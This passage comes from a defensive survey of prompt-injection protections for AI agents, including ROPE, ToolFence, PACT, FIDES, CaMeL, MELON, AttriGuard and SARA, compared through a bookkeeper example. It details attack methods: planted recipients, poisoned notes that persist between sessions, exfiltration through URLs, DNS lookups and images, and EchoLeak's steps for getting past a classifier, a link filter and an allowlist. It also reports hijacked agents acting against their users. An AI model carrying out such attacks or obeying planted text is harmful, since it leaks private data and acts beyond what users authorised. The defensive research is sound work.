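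Ma and colleagues classified all 51 attacks that used the standard attack wording and succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a particular hotel, and involved no tool call. In another 21, the harm was in the content sent to a legitimate recipient. In the remaining seven, the user had let the agent take a sensitive value from content that an attacker could write.

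Of 411 runs with no attack, 215 failed, but only 96 of those included a refusal by ROPE. Most of the other 119 also failed when run without a defence. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in untrusted text. For example, ROPE refused to pay an electricity bill because the account number was only in the bill. The NOMOS gate had the same problem.

### Changing a value in an allowed call

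In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) focus on what they call within-tool hijacking, where an attack uses the expected tool but changes one of its values. They sorted the 629 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo by the calls each one requires. In 524, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. In 85, the attacker uses only the task's tools with different values, and the other 20 fit neither group. A defence that blocked all the other attacks could therefore miss every within-tool attack and still have an overall attack success rate below 14%.

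Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, a source for each parameter and a maximum number of uses. A parameter can have one of three kinds of source:

- An attested value must equal one in the user's request or in a trusted record fixed before the task starts.
- A derived value must appear in the result of a specified tool, which the agent must already have called in this session.
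- A free value can be anything, and is only for parameters that can't direct the action.

The bookkeeper's email could have this permission, in an invented notation:

```
send_email, one use
    to          derived from get_contact, field "email"
    attachment  derived from get_invoice, field "file"
    body        free
```

Her task policy needed this kind of rule for the recipient. If the agent tries to send the email before looking up the contact, ToolFence blocks the call. It also blocks any call with a parameter that the permission doesn't list, so the model can't copy anyone else on the email. Once the email has been sent, the permission can't be used again.

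The paper's main example is a $100 payment to a company called BillPay. Both the recipient and the amount are attested values, and the permission allows one payment. An injected call to pay $100 to someone else fails because of the recipient, and a larger payment to BillPay would fail because of the amount.

If the agent needs a call that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to grant the missing permission. If it does, the agent proposes the call again and ordinary code checks the parameter values. This review is a weak point in long tasks, where an attacker can spread instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max as the agent, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the reviewing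 model granting permissions that were too broad.

ToolFence and ROPE differ most clearly in how they handle bills. If the user asks the agent to pay the account in a particular bill, ToolFence can accept the account number as a value derived from that file. ROPE doesn't treat a file as trusted just because the user named it, so its usual rule rejects the number. ToolFence lets the agent complete more tasks, but it also lets anyone who can alter the bill redirect the payment. A reasonable choice depends on who can edit the file, which neither system can determine from the request alone.

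### Different trust requirements for different parameters

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, which gives each parameter a role instead of writing new rules for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A check based only on whether the call as a whole contains untrusted data must either allow both the legitimate email and one redirected by the page, or refuse both.

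There are six roles. A target says where an action goes, a command is something a system will execute, and a credential is a secret such as a password. Content is text that the call carries, a selector picks out an object, and a control changes how the tool behaves. PACT also ranks sources by how far it trusts them:

trusted system values > the user > internal tool results > external content

A value passes the check only if its source is at least as trusted as the parameter's role requires. By default, the value of a target parameter must come from the user or a trusted system, while the value of a content parameter can come from any source. A value that combines several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one.

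These defaults would block the bookkeeper's legitimate email because she didn't type the billing address. The address came from the customer record, so it counts as an internal tool result, which ranks below user input. PACT's strictest standard roles therefore need an exception. Its most detailed setting lets a trusted procedure certify a value for a particular role, so a developer could certify addresses from the customer record as recipients.

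The three systems would treat the same values quite differently:

| Value | ROPE | ToolFence | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient from the customer record | Accepts it under RECORD | Accepts it if the permission names the contact lookup | Refuses it unless a trusted procedure certifies it |
| Recipient planted in the ticket | Refuses it | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Account number in a bill the user named | Refuses it under SOURCED | Accepts it if the permission names the bill as the source | Refuses it unless a trusted procedure certifies it |
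| False statement in the body of an email | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |

PACT can assign roles automatically from a tool's schema. For example, it labels parameters called "recipient" or "url" as targets and "body" as content. Names like "query" are ambiguous, because the parameter could hold a harmless search or a command that changes a database. On 20 real MCP tools, the automatic process assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct source 77.4% of the time.

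Fan and colleagues show that the effect of wrong roles depends on the kind of error. In a controlled test, the system still blocked 88% of attacks when half of the roles were wrong at random and some additional policies were active. It blocked 40% when every target had the role of content, because the code then let untrusted text choose recipients. A company could use automatically assigned roles as a first draft, but someone should review every parameter that can direct an action.

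### What each part contributes

The designers of all three systems removed or replaced parts to see what each one did. For ROPE, they replaced the router with fixed policies and ran GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks:

| Policy | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Default rules for every task | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Any value the agent has encountered | 35.0% | 30.6% |
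| Rules chosen for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Choosing rules for each task therefore recovered a lot of legitimate work with little loss of security. The result depended on a strong router, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in this test. With three cheaper models, attacks succeeded 1.6% to 5.8% of the time, and the agent completed only 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks when there was no attack. That is worse than using the default rules with no router, although the difference in completed tasks is only a few out of 60. Preventing the router from loosening any default rule reduced successful attacks to zero, but the agent completed even fewer tasks.

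For ToolFence, the designers used Llama 3.3 70B and a mixture of attacks through tool results and stored memory:

| Version | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| A model judges every call | 42.0% | 7.0% |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% |
| No checks on sensitive values | 45.0% | 24.0% |
| No new permissions during the task | 35.8% | 4.8% |

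Checking parameter values brought the largest improvement over controlling only which tools the agent could use. Adding permissions during the task made little difference to security but let the agent finish more work. The full system called a judging model 0.9 times per task, compared with 2.8 times when a model judged every call.

A second test started with a permission for the tool alone and added one restriction at a time. Of 285 unauthorised calls, the tool restriction stopped 31 and the source check stopped 23 more. Restrictions on the stage of the task and the number of uses then stopped 113 each. The researchers had deliberately added wrong-stage and repeated calls, so these counts don't show how common such attacks are. The five calls that got through all came from one task, in which the attacker had already deceived the user into giving the attacker's account as a new landlord's,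 which a source check can't detect.

The evidence for PACT's roles is weaker on AgentDojo. Requiring every parameter to come from the user blocked all attacks but cut benign utility to 14.4%. Accepting external content for every parameter gave 18.6% utility and 92.6% security, while using roles gave the same utility and 96.3% security. AgentDojo has only 27 attack tasks, so using roles blocked one more attack than accepting external content for every parameter. The paper also reports 100% security for what appears to be the same set-up.

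The effect is much clearer in scenarios that Fan and colleagues built to mix trusted and untrusted values, with correct labels throughout. Utility fell from 100% to 40% when the roles were removed, while security stayed at 100%. Removing the history of where values came from cut security to 80% without reducing utility from 100%. An attacker's text could then pass through a summarising tool and come out looking like an ordinary internal result.

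## Tracking untrusted content across several steps

When an agent saves what it reads, its notes can hide where an attacker's text came from, just as a tool's summary can. Suppose a stranger plants a billing address in one of Birch's tickets. On Monday, the bookkeeper asks the agent to note anything useful in Birch's new tickets, and it copies the address into its notes. On Thursday, she asks the agent to email the March invoice to Birch's billing contact, and it takes the address from its notes.

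By then, the address looks like an ordinary record in the firm's own notes. The note contains no instruction for a detector to find, so a check that examines only the latest tool result would let the email through. ROPE restricts what the agent may save, but a more general approach is to label data and keep the labels attached wherever the data goes.

### Labels for trust and confidentiality

Information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s, does this for ordinary programs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called FIDES. Every message, tool result and stored value has two labels:

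- The trust label is either trusted or untrusted. Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written any of it.
- The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

When software combines two pieces of data, the output takes the more restrictive label of each kind. If t is a trust label and R is a set of permitted readers, the rule is:

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t, R₁ ∩ R₂), where t is trusted only if t₁ and t₂ both are

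The trust half of this rule is the same as PACT's. Under the confidentiality half, if Birch and the firm may read one invoice, and Cedar and the firm may read another, only the firm may read a table that combines them.

The enforcement point then applies two tests before a side-effecting call:

- **Trust:** the call and its parameter values must all be trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** everyone who would receive the data must be in R.

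The confidentiality test limits who can receive the data, but it can't stop a planted instruction from triggering a call. With the trust test alone, the agent could still send data to someone outside R, but only if nothing untrusted had influenced the call. Costa and colleagues suggest treating these disclosures as intentional.

### The billing address in four steps

Here is the bookkeeper's case with labels attached:

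| Step | Call | What the latest result looks like | Label on the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday | Read the ticket | A message from outside the firm | Untrusted; the firm and Birch may read it |
| 2. Monday | Save the note | A confirmation | The same, now stored with the note |
| 3. Thursday | Read the note | A line in the firm's own notes | The same |
| 4. Thursday | Email the invoice | None yet, because the call is waiting for a decision | The same, now on the recipient parameter |

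At step 4, the call fails the trust test because the recipient is untrusted. It also fails the confidentiality test, because only the firm and Birch may read the invoice and the recipient is neither. The confidentiality test depends on a reliable list of Birch's addresses, which the agent must not be able to edit.

The trace works only if the label is kept through steps 2 and 3. In the formal model behind FIDES, every stored value keeps a label, and a tool that writes to the store passes on the labels of its inputs. Many real note stores have no place to store a label. If Thursday's session gives unlabelled notes the default label "trusted", the stranger's address becomes trusted.

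*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that full tracking is impractical for agents because data passes through tools that the tracking software can't see inside. PACE instead keeps an append-only log that records a separate origin for each parameter value, memory record and output field. A derived value inherits the origin of its inputs, and PACE treats anything from memory as untrusted. The memory rule would catch the planted address even if the note store had lost the address's label, but it would also mark every genuine note as untrusted. The configuration used in the paper's tests could restore some calls that the tracking had blocked, whereas its proofs cover a stricter configuration.

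### Why labels spread

A language model makes label tracking much more restrictive than it is for ordinary programs. The model processes its whole context before each call, and the surrounding software can't tell which parts influenced the output. To be safe, it has to give the output the combined label of everything in the context. If Lₜ is the context's label after tool result Oₜ, then:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ ⊔ label(Oₜ)

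The label can only become more restrictive. In the original invoice task, the agent's first call reads a ticket, so every later call is untrusted, including the email the bookkeeper asked for. Confidentiality labels spread too. If the agent reads Birch's and Cedar's invoices in one session, only the firm may read what it writes afterwards, so it can't email either client.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with no attack present:

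| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel tasks avoided the loss because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted data, as long as nothing confidential leaked. On Slack, the checks blocked nearly four fifths of the work the ordinary agent could do.

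One way to slow the spread is to pass on fewer labels. *RTBAS* (2025) uses a model's judgement and the agent's attention patterns to select the data relevant to a call, then hides the rest so that its labels don't apply. Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI, 2025) sends untrusted data to a separate agent with fewer privileges. CaMeL and FIDES also separate the choice of calls from the processing of untrusted text.

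### CaMeL: a program written in advance

CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, builds on Willison's dual-model pattern from 2023. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. In simplified notation, the bookkeeper's program could be:

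```
ticket  = read_ticket("latest")
number  = quarantined("Which invoice does this mention?", ticket)
invoice = get_invoice(number)
contact = get_contact("billing")
send_email(to=contact.email, attachment=invoice.file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. The quarantined model works like a function that extracts information from text. It can return a value, such as an invoice number, which the interpreter stores in a variable. The privileged model never sees this value, so nothing in the ticket can prompt that model to add a tool call.

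Planted text could still change a value that the program takes from the ticket, so CaMeL attaches two tags to every value: "Sources", which records where it came from, and "Readers", which records who may have it. Here, the sources of `number` would include the ticket. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the interpreter then checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. A policy could accept an invoice number from a ticket but require a recipient's address to come from the customer record.

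The tags stay with individual values, so reading the ticket doesn't make the whole session untrusted. The billing contact's address came only from the customer record, so the agent can still send the email. An attacker can make the quarantined model return the wrong invoice number, but the agent will use that number only to fetch an invoice.

The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL kept task performance comparable. But He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AttriGuard* that benign utility on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 fell from 57.6% to 38.0%, and they attributed this larger loss to the blind planning.

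Other researchers have worked on the planning language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is hard to analyse before it runs. For example, an error while processing untrusted data can change which line runs next, so the data affects the order of calls. The paper proposes a stricter language in which a checker could enforce data-flow rules in advance. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events, to verify plans before they run and check that required steps eventually happen.

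### FIDES: hidden variables and limited answers

FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses one call at a time. When a tool result arrives, code compares the label of each part with the label of the context. Any part that would make the context's label more restrictive goes into a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name. The rest stays visible, so the planner has more information than if it had to plan everything in advance.

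For the invoice task, a run could look like this:

| Planner's call | Result | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read the latest ticket | The ticket's text, untrusted | `#ticket` |
| Ask the quarantined model for the invoice number in `#ticket` | A number, untrusted | `#answer` |
| Fetch invoice `#answer` | A file, untrusted because the ticket determined which one | `#file` |
| Look up the billing contact | An address, trusted | The address itself |
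| Email `#file` to that address | A sent email | A confirmation |

Code replaces the variable names with their contents when it runs each call. The planner chose the email and its recipient without reading anything untrusted, so both are trusted, but the attachment isn't. Like PACT, FIDES can apply a different trust requirement to each parameter, so a policy can allow this email.

Sometimes the planner has to know what is in a variable before it can choose the next call. It can open the variable, but then the context takes on the variable's label and later calls may fail. Alternatively, it can ask the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no. Code forces the answer into that form, and the answer's type becomes part of its label. The types are in order of how much information they can carry:

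yes or no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. Neither can hold a planted instruction, so a policy can let the planner read the answer and still make calls with side effects. If the planner read free text from the same source, the policy would block those calls.

An attacker can still influence the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, then extracts the details into a variable hidden from the planner. A stranger's email can therefore add an event of the stranger's choosing to the calendar, but it can't make the agent forward the inbox. This seems a reasonable limit to the protection, since the user asked for an event based on whatever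 the emails contained.

### What the FIDES tests showed

With its label checks on, FIDES blocked every attack in the AgentDojo tests, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy allowed. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could still open untrusted variables. Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore isn't enough without a label check before each tool call.

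The labels in this experiment were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so the labels covered all the attacks. A firm has no list of the attacks it will face and has to judge for itself which fields strangers can write to. The tested version also left out the limited answers, which most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need, so the results provide little evidence of how well that feature works.

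GPT-4o's difficulty with variables caused part of the drop in completed tasks. It confused their names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the trust level of the context. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the drop may be smaller today.

But better models won't remove all of it. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the planner has to see data before it can choose its calls, compared with 10% or less of the travel and workspace tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked these by design, because an attacker could have written the file.

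Label checks also don't determine whether a permitted call is sensible. One user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone, which was trusted, and changed the password without opening the untrusted description. The call passed every check because no untrusted text had reached the planner.

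The guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can work out from the calls themselves. If the agent emails only clients whose accounts are overdue, anyone who sees an email go out learns something about the client's account, even if the message is empty. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every visible call after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

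### MELON: running the agent without the user's request

Instead of tracking data, a defence can test what caused a call by running the agent again with something changed and checking whether it makes the same call. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a successful injection makes the agent's next call depend mostly on the tool results and hardly at all on the user's request.

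At each step, MELON does the following:

1. The agent proposes its next call as usual.
2. MELON runs the same model a second time without the user's request or the agent's earlier calls. It gives the model all the tool results in one block, with a neutral prompt that normally leads to no tool calls unless the results contain instructions.
3. It adds any calls from this masked run to a cache.
4. It converts the proposed call and each cached call into vectors with an embedding model, and measures how similar they are.

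If φ(c) is the vector for a proposed call c, and φ(h) is the vector for a cached call h, MELON raises an alarm when:

φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|) > θ

The threshold θ is fixed in advance. In the version that *MetaPI* (2026) tested, an alarm drops the step's calls and ends the run.

The cache is needed because comparing the two runs at a single step could miss an attack. The masked run has no user task, so it goes straight to the planted instruction, while the real agent may finish the user's work first. Zhu and colleagues also considered raising an alarm whenever the masked run produced a call, but rejected this because many planted instructions fail to influence the real agent, and the alarm would then stop legitimate work for no benefit.

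### AttriGuard: weakening the tool results

AttriGuard does the opposite. It keeps the user's request but rewrites the tool results so that they have less influence on what the agent does. He and colleagues define the control effect of the tool results on a call c as:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call, and p₀(c) is that probability when the tool results supply facts but no longer steer the agent. If both are 90%, the control effect is zero. If p(c) is 90% but p₀(c) is 1%, the effect is log 90, or about 4.5, which suggests that something in the results was directing the agent.

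Hosted models don't give out these probabilities, so AttriGuard estimates the effect by checking whether the call appears again:

1. An auxiliary model rewrites each new tool result. It turns code-like structures into sentences, and turns requests into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
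2. The agent runs again with the rewritten results. AttriGuard gives it the same history of calls as the original run, because otherwise small differences in planning would build up and cause false alarms.
3. Code looks for the proposed call in the second run. If no call uses the same function, AttriGuard blocks the proposed call. If one matches exactly, the proposed call goes ahead.
4. If the function matches but the parameter values differ, a judging model decides whether the proposed call still fits the user's request.

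The real agent continues to use the original results, because rewriting can remove details it needs. He and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-4.1-mini. When there was no attack, an agent that worked only from rewritten results completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the full system. More rewriting also improved security. When AttriGuard only turned structures into sentences, 12.2% of attacks succeeded, but none did when it also turned requests into reports.

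Neither method guarantees protection against an attacker who adapts. On 61 AgentDojo scenarios with Gemini 2.5, such an attacker succeeded against MELON in 82.0% of cases within 200 attempts, and against AttriGuard in 6.6%.

### Why causation does not settle permission

The AttriGuard failures all have the same explanation. In every one, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website. The planted text that worked contained no command and only mentioned that more information was available there. Rewriting had no command to weaken, and an agent looking for information might well visit the site anyway, so the call appeared in both runs.

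The opposite error is also possible. If the bookkeeper types "do what John's email says", the email causes the agent to send the invoice to the new auditor. MELON's masked run would probably produce the same call from the email alone, so MELON would block work she had asked for. Work by He and colleagues excludes tasks in which the user lets editable content fully determine the action, because an attacker who can edit that content doesn't need to steer the agent.

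A call's cause and its permission are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result caused the call | The agent emails the auditor because John's email asks for it and she told the agent to follow that email | The agent copies an outside address because a ticket asks for it |
| No tool result caused the call | The agent emails Birch's invoice as she asked | The agent attaches the wrong invoice by mistake |

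Causal tests are also weak against the saved billing address, because the user's request causes the email even though the stranger determines where it goes. The note contains a fact and no instruction, so MELON's masked run would probably produce no matching call. AttriGuard is designed to preserve facts when it rewrites a result, so the second run would probably use the stranger's address too, and the email would go ahead.

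### How SARA separates causes from permission

SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, records which actions tool results have proposed, but doesn't use that record alone to allow or refuse a call. Its other two sources of information are an authorisation contract and an audited history of completed calls.

The contract comes from the user's request. Each entry specifies a kind of effect, an operation, its scope and any values the user gave. For the bookkeeper's original request, it could contain:

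```
effect      send information out
operation   email an invoice
scope       the invoice in Birch's latest ticket,
            to Birch's billing contact
values      none supplied
```

The contract limits the effects the agent may cause but doesn't list every call, so the agent can search for the invoice in whatever way works. Content the agent reads later cannot add entries to the contract.

After each tool result, SARA runs a separate model, the Action Probe, which receives only the result and the tool descriptions. The probe determines whether the text could by itself prompt a particular tool call. If so, it records the tool and any parameter values the text proposes. For example, it links the address in "forward the report to this address" to the email tool's recipient parameter, but treats an address listed as contact information as ordinary data.

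The probe doesn't try to decide whether the text is malicious, since a genuine customer's request can also prompt a call. If Fₜ is the record at step t, Qₜ is the set of tools the text proposes and Mₜ is the set of proposed parameter values, then a result that prompts an action updates the record as follows:

Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ ∪ {(Qₜ, Mₜ)}

Other tool results leave the record unchanged, and entries stay in it for the whole task. A request planted in the first ticket is therefore still taken into account when the agent composes an email ten calls later.

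The first entry also switches on full review for the rest of the task. Every call with side effects then needs authorisation. A read-only call needs it only if a tool result has proposed that tool and the user's request doesn't directly determine the call's parameter values. Calls run without full review until the probe finds something, so the system depends heavily on the probe detecting the first planted request.

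### The audited history and the three tests

SARA's audited history lets the agent use details it finds, such as a file identifier. The history contains only the calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, along with their results. It excludes the agent's own statements, so the agent can't create evidence by claiming that the user approved something.

If a read-only call skipped review after the probe had found a proposed action, the call's result can fill in details but can't by itself establish a new recipient, permission or amount.

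When the agent proposes a call that needs full review, SARA applies three tests:

1. **Goal support:** the operation, target and scope must be within the contract. Sharing a folder publicly would fail because the bookkeeper only asked for an email.
2. **Chain support:** the objects the call depends on must come from successful earlier calls that served the task. An invoice file passes if the agent fetched it while following her request.
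3. **Argument support:** every parameter value needs an acceptable basis, which can be her request, the audited history or a default that doesn't widen the task.

If G, C and A stand for passing the three tests, a call runs only when all of them hold:

Authorised = G ∧ C ∧ A

An attacker can exploit the history by planting the same value twice. Suppose one Birch ticket contains a request for the agent to send the invoice to an outside address, and a second ticket lists that address as Birch's billing contact. The agent reads the first ticket, searches for the contact and finds the second. The address appears in the result of an allowed, successful search, so the history would ordinarily support it.

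SARA blocks this with a rule the paper calls No-History-Promotion. If a tool result has proposed a value for an action, finding that value again later can't give it authority, and the value can't pass as a harmless default. It can still pass if the user's request independently supports it. For example, if the bookkeeper had typed the address herself, the agent could use it even though a ticket had also proposed it.

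### What the ablation shows

The paper removed one part of SARA at a time and repeated the tests with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SARA | 0.06% | 63.4% | 0.17% | 54.9% |
| No record of proposed actions | 3.37% | 62.1% | 3.02% | 53.2% |
| No veto from the argument test | 2.49% | 64.5% | 2.73% | 56.5% |
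| No rule against repetition | 0.65% | 64.8% | 0.75% | 54.6% |
| No audited history | 0.00% | 53.5% | 0.12% | 42.1% |

Across AgentDojo's 3,528 attack runs, removing the record raised the number of successful attacks from about 2 to about 119. This version of SARA still checked side-effecting calls against the contract and the history, but it could not trace an action to the earlier tool result that had proposed it.

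Without the veto from the argument test, about 88 attacks succeeded. When no attack was present, the veto lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 69.2% to 66.7%.

The rule against repetition affects fewer cases. Removing it let through about 21 more attacks and had no consistent effect on how much work the agent completed. Without the audited history, slightly fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 10 to 13 percentage points less of the users' work while under attack.

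### Where SARA can fail

SARA's code enforces the final decision, but a model makes many of the judgements behind it, including whether a result prompts an action and whether a call fits the user's goal. According to the paper, these judgements can be wrong in either direction, and SARA gives no formal guarantee. The probe also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it, as with other screening models. The tests used four standard attack wordings, so they don't show how well SARA would handle an attack worded to make a planted request look like plain data.

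SARA also clears its records when a task ends. On Monday, saving a note is part of the bookkeeper's request, so the contract would allow it. On Thursday, the record of proposed actions starts empty, and the note contains only a name and an address. The probe would probably treat the note as ordinary data, and the agent would then send the email to the stranger without full review. To prevent this, the note needs a label that remains after the task ends.

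## Restricting outbound communication

The stranger's address in the bookkeeper's notes does no harm until the agent sends something to it. An attacker who gets past the earlier checks must still get the firm's data out to steal it, so the firm can also limit where its agents can send data.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks in terms of a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Blocking the source is hard. One 2025 attack on ChatGPT read like an ordinary work email and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says software that screens incoming text doesn't usually catch such attacks. Ordinary code can control the sinks more reliably, but only if the firm has found all of them.

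### The routes out

| Route | How data leaves |
|---|---|
| Email and chat | In the text, an attachment or an extra recipient |
| Web requests | In a form, a file upload or a call to another company's service |
| URLs | In the address itself, which the receiving site can log |
| Images and link previews | In an address that the agent writes and the chat window, mail program or messaging app then fetches |
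| Name lookups | In the name of the site that the agent tries to reach |
| Code pushes | In a file, branch name or comment in a repository that outsiders can read |
| Shared documents | In text the agent adds to a document that an outsider can already open |
| Changed access rights | The file stays where it is, but an outsider can now open it |

Name lookups can leak data and are easy to overlook. Before a computer connects to a site, it queries the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's numeric address. Other servers forward this query to a server responsible for the domain, which the domain's owner can run. If the agent tries to reach `4210.stranger.example`, the owner of `stranger.example` can learn the number 4210 even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

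Images are also hard to control because they can be loaded without a tool call. When a chat window displays the model's answer, it may fetch any image the answer refers to, which sends a request to whatever address the model wrote without passing through the enforcement point.

### Why a read-only web fetch sends data

A web fetch can send data out, even though it changes nothing on the firm's systems and a developer could reasonably label it read-only. The request contains the full URL, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log requested URLs. A stranger could submit a ticket that gets the agent to fetch a page on the stranger's site with an invoice total in the URL, then read the total in the site's log, whatever the page contained.

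A web fetch belongs in the side-effecting group because it sends data out. So does a web search, since the search company receives the query. DRIFT and ROPE both let read-only calls through, so they would allow a fetch or search that was mislabelled as read-only.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to collect private data and send it out. Willison lists 17 reported cases in products from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, and says vendors fixed most of them by blocking the route used to send data out. People who combine tools from different vendors don't get that protection, because no single vendor controls the combination.

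Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as human approval.

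The main difference is in C. The trifecta covers only the theft of data, whereas Meta's rule also covers deletions, payments and other changes. Here is how the two apply to different versions of the bookkeeper's agent:

| Version | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads tickets and invoices, and emails anyone | Present | Needs supervision |
| Reads tickets and invoices, and can delete invoices but can't send anything | Absent | Needs supervision |
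| Reads tickets and invoices, and emails only the billing contact on record | Absent if the contact is the only possible recipient | Allowed |
| Reads only invoices the firm wrote, and emails anyone | Absent | Allowed |

Her actual request needs all three abilities, because the agent must read the ticket to identify the invoice, access the private invoice, and email it. Willison advises removing one ability, and restricting the email tool to one recipient comes close to removing the third. Meta explicitly treats an agent that can email only trusted recipients as lacking C.

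The firm could also split the work between two sessions, much as CaMeL divides it between two models. The first session reads the ticket and returns only an invoice number, and code checks the number's format. The second starts with an empty context, fetches that invoice and sends it.

Both rules depend on what counts as untrusted. With the saved billing address, Thursday's session reads only the firm's own notes and records before it sends the email, so it appears to have just B and C. The rule would allow the email unless the firm treats the notes as untrustworthy. Meta suggests filtering an agent's data by who wrote it, which would help only if the notes kept that information.

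Meta also says that its rule doesn't replace least privilege. An agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes or give the user false information.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. An outsider could send one email and later receive confidential data without the employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past a series of controls:

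1. A classifier screened incoming content for planted instructions. The attacker's email read like a request to its human recipient, so the classifier missed it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email and put it in the same context as internal documents.
3. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise one of the standard ways to write a link.
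4. The chat window loaded images automatically, so an image address with data in it could leak that data as soon as the answer appeared.
5. The browser allowed images only from a list of sites, which blocked the attacker's own. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other URLs on request, and it passed the data on.

Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. It told customers they didn't need to act and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral also mention changes that strip this kind of link and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's context. Those options address the mixing in step 2, but Copilot may then miss a relevant email from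 a client.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. That seems too strong, because EchoLeak was also a researchers' demonstration, and others had shown similar leaks since 2023. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in the same product that required the victim to click a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024.

### A similar leak in 2026

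PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison discussed in May 2026, concerns an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a Teams message. PromptArmor found that the agent didn't ask when the recipient was the user.

Even a message that an agent sends only to its own user can leak data. In Cowork, these messages could contain images from outside sites, and the agent could obtain download links that worked for anyone who had them. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had uploaded a skill, a file of reusable instructions, that contained planted text. The agent put download links into the addresses of images on the attacker's site and sent the user a message containing those images. When the user opened the message, the attacker's site received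 the links, and the attacker could download the files.

The attack succeeded in all five trials without anyone approving a send, though five trials are too few to estimate a success rate. The exemption treated the user's inbox as a private destination, but opening a message could trigger requests to outside sites.

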